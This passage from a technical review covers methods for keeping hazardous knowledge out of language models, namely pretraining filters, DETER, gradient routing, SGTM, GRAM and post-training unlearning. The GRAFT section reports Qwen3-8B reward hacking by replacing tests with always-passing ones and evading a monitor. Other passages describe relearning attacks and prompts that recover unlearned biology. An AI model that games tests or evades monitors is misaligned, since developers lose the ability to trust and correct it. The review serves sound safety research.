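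Written answers to common health questions showed a clearer difference between the methods. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, rated answers correct 10 to 20 times less often after token filtering than without filtering (Rathi and Radford give both figures), while document filtering reduced correctness less. One model trained with loss masking wrote, in the style of a health leaflet, that bullying, peer pressure and social media cause botulism, a form of food poisoning. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can produce nonsense instead of stating that it doesn't know.

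Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in its prompt. Their largest model is far too small to rule this out.

A filter also has to start early. Delaying it by 40 per cent of pretraining made it about ten times less effective. This is useful for a company that controls access to its models, because it could pretrain one filtered model for the public, then train a copy on the missing subject for trusted users, without starting from scratch.

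Token removal was also the hardest method to reverse by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles until each matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after pretraining. Loss masking required 3 times as much text as RMU, and document filtering required 1.5 times as much.

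### Training the model against a subject

A filter only withholds text, and in *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL asked whether the removed documents could also be used to make the subject harder for the model to learn later. Their method interrupts pretraining at regular intervals with a step of gradient ascent on those documents.

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves the parameters the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient, so the model gets worse at predicting the text. Using it on a finished model tends to damage general abilities as well. In DETER, ordinary training continues between the ascent steps and can repair some of that damage.

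The update rule for the ascent steps is

θ⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ = Update(θ⁽ˢ⁾, ∇L_F(θ⁽ˢ⁾); c × ηₜ), for s = 0, …, S − 1

Here θ⁽⁰⁾ is the model's parameters after t steps of pretraining, and S is the number of consecutive ascent steps. Update is one step of the usual training algorithm, which lowers whatever loss it receives. L_F is the negative of the ordinary loss on removed medical documents, so lowering L_F raises the model's medical loss. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of an ordinary step, and c scales the ascent step. With the simplest training algorithm, the rule adds c × ηₜ times the gradient of the medical loss to the parameters. In most of their main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi took one ascent step after every 50 ordinary ones, with c = 5. This added about 2 per cent to the computation.

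They used different thresholds for removing documents and for training against them. The filter removed 20 per cent of the corpus, including 99 per cent of the medical documents, although fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. For the ascent steps, they used only the most clearly medical documents, which made up 5 per cent of the corpus. About 94 per cent of these were medical. The stricter threshold makes sense because the model learns to predict a harmless document badly if it is wrongly included in the ascent steps, whereas wrongly filtering it out only removes it from the training data.

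Training algorithms usually keep a running record of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi found that the ascent steps needed a separate one. When both kinds of step shared a record, the model performed far worse on medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the additional loss in performance disappeared within the first few steps of recovery fine-tuning. Sharing a record also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

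### Results of DETER

Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical articles, each model needed before its medical loss matched that of an unfiltered model. They compared DETER with document filtering alone, token removal, and document filtering followed by RMU. The last two columns of the table show how much each model's loss on correct answers to biology exam questions exceeded the unfiltered model's before recovery fine-tuning.

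| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering | Biology: document filtering | Biology: DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.16M | 0.17M | 0.39M | 3.05 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 0.17M | 0.47M | 4.07 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 0.16M | 1.58M | 13.53 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M | 0.23M | 0.15M | 2.09M | 20.36 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

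For the largest model, recovery took 20 times as much text with DETER as with document filtering alone. The advantage grew with each increase in model size, but the last increase is not a clean comparison because Glarou and Jaggi also lowered c to 3 for the largest model. They pretrained only one model for each setting.

The protection is still slight in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens, or about 50 steps of fine-tuning. The gain over token removal also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past the point of recovery, the DETER models remained worse at medical exam questions than those with document filtering alone, but eventually matched the token-filtered ones. DETER seems to slow the relearning of medical text more than it limits what the model can eventually answer.

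DETER considerably harmed the model's performance in biology. The loss rose by 0.59, which means that the model gave each token of a correct answer, on average, only about 55 per cent of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Most of this damage came from the document filter, which raised the loss by 0.44 by itself. Token removal and RMU did more harm than DETER at this size, with rises of 1.01 and 1.13. DETER raised the loss far more in medicine than in biology, by 4.09, but by only 0.16 in other subjects.

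The timing of the ascent steps mattered. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, at 521 million parameters, recovery took only 1.06 times as much text as with document filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times for DETER. Starting the ascent steps earlier in pretraining, after 60 per cent of it, raised DETER's figure to 16 times but did more damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in its training has not yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, so the ascent steps harm features that both need. They did not examine the models' internal activity to check this.

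Glarou and Jaggi also tried six gentler objectives, such as making the model's medical predictions more uniform, but none gave as good a trade-off as plain gradient ascent. In the smallest model, the ascent steps helped even without a document filter, but they worked much better with one. Without the filter, the model keeps learning medicine from ordinary training while the ascent steps counteract that learning, and a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives. An obvious next step is to combine DETER with token filtering, which they leave to later work.

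### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

Developers usually want a model to decline questions about a dangerous subject rather than make up answers, even if it knows little about the subject. A common objection to filtering is that declining requires knowledge of the subject, because a model that has never read about weapons may fail to recognise a question about them.

The evidence for the objection comes mainly from toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that developers may have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that is better at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices but did not eliminate them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) added toxic posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data. When these made up 10 per cent of the data, the model's score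 on one measure of toxicity rose from 41.4 to 49.5. Prompting the model to avoid toxicity then lowered the score to 29.1, and a mild adjustment of its internal activity lowered it to 16.3. Both techniques worked less well on a model trained only on clean data.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of each. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when it only had to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the form of the refusal may have been part of the problem.

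Their explanation reconciles most of these findings. A model that has never seen medical tokens can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text doesn't stand out this way, because the words of an insult also occur in harmless sentences, and the model has to judge how the writer is using them. This may also explain why document filtering did poorly, since it leaves scattered medical passages in the training data, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text.

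Rathi and Radford checked this explanation by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. Classifiers trained on filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as those trained on unfiltered models, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So, at least at this size and in medicine, a model can refuse a whole subject without knowing it, but it probably needs some knowledge of the subject to refuse one part and help with another. A developer would have trouble getting a model trained without virology to discuss vaccines but refuse to help with dangerous work on the same viruses.

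If a model refuses questions about a filtered subject because they are unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects. Rathi and Radford's experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because its ordinary requests were of a kind the models had seen often.

### Learning to understand text without writing it

Where a model has to recognise harmful text in detail, a developer can try to teach it to read the text without teaching it to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version of this SLUNG. A classifier gives each token a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the model should not learn to write it and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

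−Σ [lᵢ × fᵢ + (1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

In one variant, fᵢ is 0, which is equivalent to Rathi and Radford's loss masking. In the other, fᵢ is log(1 − p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), which penalises the model for giving a harmful token a high probability. In both, the model still reads the harmful tokens and learns to predict the harmless ones that follow, which should lead it to understand the harmful tokens.

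Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, an open model whose data had already been filtered for toxicity, and mixed in about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents. Both variants made the model better at recognising toxic comments, and improved it more than ordinary training on the same documents did. The model also wrote much less toxic text than it did after ordinary training. Adding only harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, which supports Longpre and Li's side of the argument about toxicity. The benefits persisted after fine-tuning on instructions, though the variant with the penalty became slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

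A second experiment shows more clearly that what a model loses depends on which tokens are masked. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, treating only the authors' names as harmful. When asked about these authors, a model trained on everything used a name in 34.3 per cent of its answers and was fully correct in 28.2 per cent. A model trained with the names masked used one in 4.1 per cent and was fully correct in 20.8 per cent, so it had learned facts about people it almost never named. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the masked tokens carried the medical facts, and the model lost most of its medical knowledge.

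SLUNG therefore suits toxicity better than hazardous science. An insult does harm when the model writes it, but the model's understanding of how a pathogen spreads could itself help an attacker, especially one who can fine-tune an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues did not test refusals or recovery fine-tuning. They also did not train a model from scratch, which they say would be necessary to find out whether SLUNG makes models harder to manipulate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) addresses the harder case of knowledge with both good and bad uses, and proposes marking the relevant tokens instead of deleting them.

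## Keeping a subject in parts of the network that can be switched off

A developer who filters virology out of the training data needs a second model to serve a vaccine laboratory as well as the public, and every further combination of subjects takes another training run. The developer can instead train one model on everything and confine each restricted subject to a known set of parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters before releasing the model, or keep them and switch them on only for trusted users.

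Ordinary training doesn't confine a subject to particular parts of the network, because any passage can change any parameter. Knowledge of viruses, for example, ends up spread across the network, mixed with grammar and chemistry. Trying to find and remove it after training has not worked well. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models quickly relearn a concept after researchers cut out the parts that seemed to hold it. The paper proposes deciding where the knowledge should go before the model learns it.

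### Gradient routing

Gradient routing changes backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, calculating how a small change in each part would have affected the error. Gradient routing puts a weight, α, on each connection along the way. If v is one part of the network and the sum runs over every part u that receives its output, the altered gradient for a training example is

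∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(v, u) × ∂̃L/∂̃u × ∂u/∂v

where the tilde marks a gradient that the weights have altered. With every α at 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the connection, so nothing behind it learns from the example by that path. The developer chooses different weights for different examples. The weights act only on the way back, and the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

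Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove a subject from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to forget what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers, used gradient routing to steer what the model learned from these stories towards those units, and deleted the units after training. A little fine-tuning on the other stories then repaired some of the damage. When they had labelled every story that mentioned the subject, filtering those stories out of the training data was harder to reverse than gradient routing. When they had labelled only some, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, but the model also became worse at the other stories.

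A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so deletion alone was far too destructive. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web pages and 20 on two virology papers, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above on web pages. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement made little difference, so the method had affected more of the subject than those words. But fine-tuning on two papers is a very weak test of whether someone could restore the knowledge.

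### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The models are transformers, the usual design for language models. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of units called an MLP, which processes the result for each token separately. SGTM reserves a few heads and units in every layer as forget parameters. In the largest model, each layer reserves one of its 32 heads and 64 of its 4,096 units. All other parameters are retain parameters.

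A classifier marks some training examples as forget domain and others as retain domain, and leaves the rest unlabelled. For example, the forget domain might be biology and the training data an encyclopedia.

An article on cell division has the forget label. The model predicts its tokens using all the parameters, and backpropagation computes a gradient for all of them. SGTM then replaces the gradient of the retain parameters with zero:

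∇θ = (∇θ_forget, 0)

The training step therefore changes only the forget parameters. The retain parameters help to predict the article but learn nothing from it.

When a text has the retain label, such as an article on a medieval siege, SGTM sets the forget parameters to zero before the model processes it, and only the retain parameters learn. This keeps the model's general knowledge from depending on parameters that will later be deleted.

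A biography of a botanist has no label. The model trains on it in the ordinary way, and every parameter can change.

At the end of training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero permanently.

SGTM differs from the original method mainly in that it computes the full gradient before discarding part of it. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient during backpropagation, which also distorts what the remaining parameters learn and lets forget-domain text update some connections. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia, the original method's final losses were about as high as those of a filtered model one fifth of the way through training.

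### Absorption and leakage

The botanist's biography could add knowledge of biology to the retain parameters. If unlabelled texts always did so, SGTM would be no better than a filter that had missed the same texts. An effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption prevents this. Labelled articles first build up knowledge of biology in the forget parameters. Those parameters then help to predict the biological passages in the biography, which leaves less error for the retain parameters to correct. The retain parameters therefore tend to learn less from these passages, and more of the learning happens in the forget parameters.

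A comparison with DEMix, an older design, supports this explanation. DEMix gives each domain its own module and uses only one at a time, so the forget module isn't used to predict unlabelled text and can't absorb anything from it. When Cloud and colleagues left some of the forest stories unlabelled, deleting DEMix's forget module did not remove the subject.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They gave the trained model new, unlabeled stories and measured the size of the gradients. Spanish stories mainly affected the forget parameters, and English stories mainly affected the retain parameters. But the retain parameters still received almost as large a gradient from Spanish as from English. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters,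 but they did not study it.

With 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model had nearly the same Spanish loss after the deletion as a model that had read no Spanish. SGTM gave a better trade-off between removing Spanish and keeping English than a filter that missed the same 1 per cent. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, at about the level that model had reached after 80 per cent of its training.

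The researchers also measured leakage, the extent to which unlabelled text still teaches the part of the model that remains:

leakage = forget-domain tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled forget-domain tokens that the SGTM model read

In one run, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or 0.0067. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

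At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If 1 per cent leakage also held for web text, the 82,000 documents that EleutherAI's filter might have missed would teach a model about as much as 820 documents would. That is a large assumption, because even the biggest of these models is tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words. Dangerous virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine, so the model would have a much less obvious signal for sending it to the right parameters.

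### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled each article with one subject. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, so the labels had natural errors and the researchers didn't need to add any.

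The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is the percentage less training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
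|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models became better at general subjects, because the compute saved on biology was used to train them on more text about everything else. SGTM made the model slightly worse at these subjects. Shilov and colleagues give this penalty as 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another.

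They conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter. Whenever the models had the same loss on other subjects during training, the SGTM model did have the higher loss on biology, but the choice between the finished models is less clear. Using SGTM instead of the weak filter cut the remaining biology from the equivalent of 5 per cent of the training compute to 1 per cent, but raised the penalty on neighbouring subjects from 7 to 38 per cent. A developer would need to be very worried about the remaining biology to accept that increase.

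SGTM resisted recovery fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than the unlearning method RMU. The trade-off looked similar when the researchers removed military history instead of biology, so it doesn't seem to be specific to biology.

The model was bad at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent, which is a more serious problem for controlling access. One attention head and 64 units per layer probably could not learn what a whole network normally would. Trusted users would therefore have gained little from having the forget parameters switched on.

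Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with more forget units, in which biology articles could also change some of the shared parameters. The penalty on biology was 30 per cent before the deletion and 88 per cent after it. The complete model was much more useful, but the public model kept more biology than with either filter. Isolating a subject thoroughly makes it harder to learn well, because learning it well seems to require the rest of the network.

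### A module for each restricted subject

Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to make that choice adjustable and to handle several subjects at once. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. If E₁ is the layer's ordinary MLP, which they call the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in), for i = 2, …, N

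where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The developer sets these switches to match a user's capability profile.

When the model trains on a batch of virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the batch, but the shared parameters, which include the core, learn from it only with a fixed probability (one half in the experiments on real subjects). GRAM therefore deliberately lets some virology into the shared network. On general text, the shared parameters always learn, and the algorithm sometimes also switches on a random module so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

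Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as the ordinary one. In experiments on children's stories, they varied the probability that the shared parameters learned from restricted text. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on subjects with their modules on. But it also raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 on subjects with their modules off, so the removal became much less effective.

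The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training data had about 16 billion general tokens and 40 million on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers tested five profiles, one with no restricted subject and four with one each.

Filtering took five training runs to produce these profiles. GRAM produced all five in a single run with the same compute as one ordinary model, and it closely matched the filtered models on general text, enabled subjects and disabled subjects. The compute saving grows with the number of profiles, and four modules allow 16 combinations. The model did no worse on virology when all four modules were on, although it had never trained in that configuration. On the children's stories, the method still worked with 20 modules.

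Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained with filtering or GRAM fell further behind an ordinary model on the disabled subjects but stayed close to it on everything else. This is the best evidence so far that such methods will work in large models. However, the two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did suspiciously well on virology with its module on. The researchers attribute this to changing how they combined gradients at that size without making a matching change to how often the model saw restricted text.

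GRAM can match a filter without removing most of a subject. In a 200-million-parameter test, its ratio on the disabled subjects was 0.69, meaning that an ordinary model would have needed 69 per cent of its training to do as well. In the children's stories, the ratio was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering. Much of what helps a model predict specialised text is general knowledge of language, which it learns anyway. In the experiments on real subjects, the general data also included educational web pages, some of which presumably discussed viruses and computer security. These results can't be compared fairly with SGTM's 99 per cent penalty on biology, which looks far stronger, because the subjects, labels and amounts of data differ too much.

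A simpler method gets most of the saving. A developer can train a model on general text, freeze it, and then train a small add-on for each restricted subject using the standard LoRA technique. The shared network never learns from the restricted text. Roland and colleagues found that this method matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did with the same compute. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once, because the LoRA add-ons interfered with one another. It also did much better when half the training data had no labels, presumably because of absorption. Its ratio on the disabled subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering.

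A developer with reliable labels, whose users each need one restricted subject, has little reason to choose GRAM. The case for it is stronger when labels are poor, as they usually are for web text. The researchers expect that using it in a commercial model would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

### Data owners and memorised text

The same idea can give data owners control over their own data. A newspaper might let a developer use its archive but want the option to withdraw it later. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner can train a separate module on its own texts without handing them over. The developer combines the modules into one model and can leave any of them out without retraining the rest. Because each module corresponds to an owner rather than a hazard, nobody needs a classifier to decide which module a text belongs to.

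Language models can also memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, which is a problem when a passage is private or under copyright. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) reserve some units for memorisation and activate the same subset of them each time a given text appears. The word-for-word memory of a repeated text tends to collect in its subset, while what it has in common with other texts can go into the shared units. When the reserved units were switched off, small models trained on children's stories had a high loss on the repeated texts, which a normally trained model predicts almost perfectly.

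This works only if the training program recognises repeated texts. When the identifying number was wrong half the time, the method isolated memorised text much less well. That could be a problem with web text, where copies of an article often differ slightly. Roland and colleagues say that the same researchers' *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to large numbers of individual facts, but does less than GRAM to keep forget-domain text from changing the shared parameters.

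### Routing unwanted behaviour

Filtering has worked poorly on dispositions, and gradient routing may do better. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Developers often use an automatic monitor to detect such cheating and lower the score, but this penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

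Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of units to an existing model, and the developer deletes one set, the forget units, after training. When the monitor flags an answer, only the forget units learn from it. Both sets learn from all other answers. The monitor never changes an answer's score in the main task, so the model gains nothing by evading it. The researchers also trained the model without its forget units on separate programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat.

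In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, had to solve arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program and returning it with a test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by dropping the rule that each number may be used only once, which the monitor missed. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but dropped the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. With GRAFT, it replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of its answers during training, but almost never cheated in any way after the deletion. The share of puzzles it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

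Adding the extra units and deleting them was not enough by itself to stop the cheating. When Ward and colleagues let both sets of units learn from every answer, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of cases after they deleted the forget units. The experiment suggests that a developer can remove a disposition without recognising every instance of it. But in this experiment the monitor caught the kind of cheating that the model used most. A monitor that missed that kind would have sent few answers to the forget units.

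### Securing the complete model

A company that filters virology out of its training data has no model with expert knowledge of the subject for thieves to steal. GRAM stores that knowledge in modules on the company's servers, so anyone who steals all the parameters gets the dangerous modules too. A mistake in the software that sets the switches could also give the wrong user access. The risk grows with the quality of the modules. SGTM's strictest version would be a poor target for thieves because its complete model knows so little biology, but that also makes it of little use to a hospital.

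Post-training may change even the public version, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. Like Shilov and colleagues, they relied on the loss because the models were too small or the tests too limited to show what a user could do with the remaining knowledge. Deleting parameters also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, so Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with filtering.

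Cloud and colleagues hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than a filter can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

Before publishing an open-weight model, the developer can delete the restricted parameters so that users cannot switch them back on. The developer still has the complete version, and must either guard it for as long as it is worth stealing or destroy it and give up the option of offering it to trusted users.

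## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

Filtering and gradient routing both require the developer to know, before pretraining ends, what the model should not learn. Developers often find out later, when they discover private or illegal material in the training data, when someone asks them to delete personal records, or when a programming library changes and the model keeps recommending withdrawn functions. The developer could delete the text and train again from scratch, but for a leading model that takes weeks or months, and new requests would arrive in the meantime. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by changing the existing model.

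Much of the early research responded to privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. California gives a business 45 days to answer such a request, or 90 with an extension. Researchers usually assume that these rights extend to models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is still open to debate. Researchers later began to target hazardous knowledge as well. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* adds a more speculative use, removing what a model knows about its own training and testing so that it can't exploit that knowledge.

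### The retraining standard

Researchers usually define success by comparison with a model that never saw the text. If D is the original training data, D_F the part to forget and θ the trained model, an unlearning algorithm U should give

U(θ, D_F) ≈ Train(D without D_F)

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) take the ≈ sign to mean that the two models behave similarly, so both give uninformative or irrelevant answers to questions about the forgotten text. Stricter definitions also compare the parameters and have to allow for chance, because two ordinary training runs on the same data produce different models.

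A developer can guarantee a match only by preparing for it before training, for instance by splitting the data into parts, training on each separately, and later retraining only on the part that a deletion affects. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add such a scheme to a finished model and that it is very expensive at the scale of current models. Nearly all unlearning of language models is therefore approximate and has no guarantee.

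*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) defines unlearning for safety purposes as removing a capability rather than the influence of particular documents. The developer supplies examples of what the model should and should not be able to do, which need not come from the training data. The researchers then fine-tune the model to recover the capability, and judge the unlearning by how well the model performs in the forget domain after the most successful of several attempts. The standard for comparison is still a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

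### The main objectives

Most methods fine-tune the model with two terms, one that damages its performance on forget-domain text and one that protects everything else. Gradient difference is the simplest. It minimises

−L_forget + L_retain

where each L is the ordinary loss on examples of one kind. The minus sign turns training on the forget-domain text into gradient ascent, the procedure that DETER applies during pretraining. Without the retain term, the model quickly gets worse at everything.

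The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing long after the model has stopped reproducing the text. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as it succeeds. It minimises

−(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π(x) / π₀(x)))

where π(x) is the probability that the model now gives to a forget-domain text x, π₀(x) is the probability that it gave before unlearning, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating shows how this works. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r = π(x)/π₀(x). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β set to 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely, and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely.

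Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, sets an explicit stopping point by measuring the model's loss on similar text that it never trained on and raising the loss on each forgotten example only to that level. This is closer to the retraining standard, since a model that had never seen a text would have an ordinary loss on it rather than an extremely high one. In three runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method matched gradient difference while training on retain-domain text only at every tenth step. It was less reliable on news articles, where 93 per cent of the validation examples in one of three runs had not reached the target loss when training ended.

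RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. If h(t) is the activity at a chosen layer when the model reads token t, the forget term is

Σ ‖h(t) − c × u‖²

where u is a random direction, fixed before training, and c sets how far to push. The retain term keeps the activity on other text close to what it was. Later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the forget-domain text says, and so have little to work with.

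A random direction works because it almost certainly doesn't correspond to any concept in the model. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond forgetting* that it is unlikely to closely match the direction of any given concept. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 (on a scale where 1 is identical) is less than one in a hundred million. Using a close variant of RMU, they pushed Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, in a random direction. Its score on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4 per cent to 25.6, about the level of guessing, and its MMLU score fell from 58.4 to 55.9.

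When Dang and colleagues used a meaningful direction instead, the model still forgot, but it also changed in other ways. A direction associated with truthful answers raised its score on one test of truthfulness from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent. A direction from negative towards positive sentiment cut the share of negative reviews that the model recognised as negative from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent. Unlearning can therefore alter a disposition unrelated to the forget domain, and a developer who measured only WMDP and MMLU would miss the change.

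### Why the removal is usually shallow

All these methods measure success by what the model does on the training examples, but a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge that is still in its parameters. Lee and colleagues showed this under the best possible conditions for unlearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model trained from random parameters to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. Experiments with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the forget domain, had the same result.

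So even perfect imitation of a retrained model does not remove the knowledge if the imitation starts from parameters that contain it. Fine-tuning finds a small change that produces the right outputs, and doing so does not require removing the underlying knowledge. A follow-up prompt may be enough to expose the difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that asking an NPO-treated model to reconsider its answers raised its score on hazardous biology from 24.9 to 47.8 per cent.

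Forgetting also spreads unpredictably. Zhang (2025), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on tasks with randomly chosen answers to make them guess. After training on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models also guessed on new examples. After training on science questions, they guessed on those questions but answered very similar ones correctly, and they began to guess on entailment, which they had not been trained to forget. Task difficulty did not predict whether forgetting would spread, but forgetting spread somewhat more when the model had initially been less confident and when its internal activity varied less between examples. Even where the models guessed on every new example, a simple classifier using their internal activity could still do the task reliably.

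Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a geometrical explanation. They broke down an 8-billion-parameter model's activity on forget-domain text into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them. A few dominant directions, shared by many different examples, account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activity along these directions, and recovery fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. The researchers derive an approximate rule for the share of the change along direction k that T steps of fine-tuning will reverse:

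share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Fine-tuning that reverses 95 per cent of the change along one direction would reverse only 3 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats training as approximately linear, which is a strong simplification for a large network, but the measurements show the same pattern.

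### When harmless training brings knowledge back

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning even when the training data contains nothing from the forget domain. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. In another, training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. This matters even to developers who aren't concerned about attackers, because their customers routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

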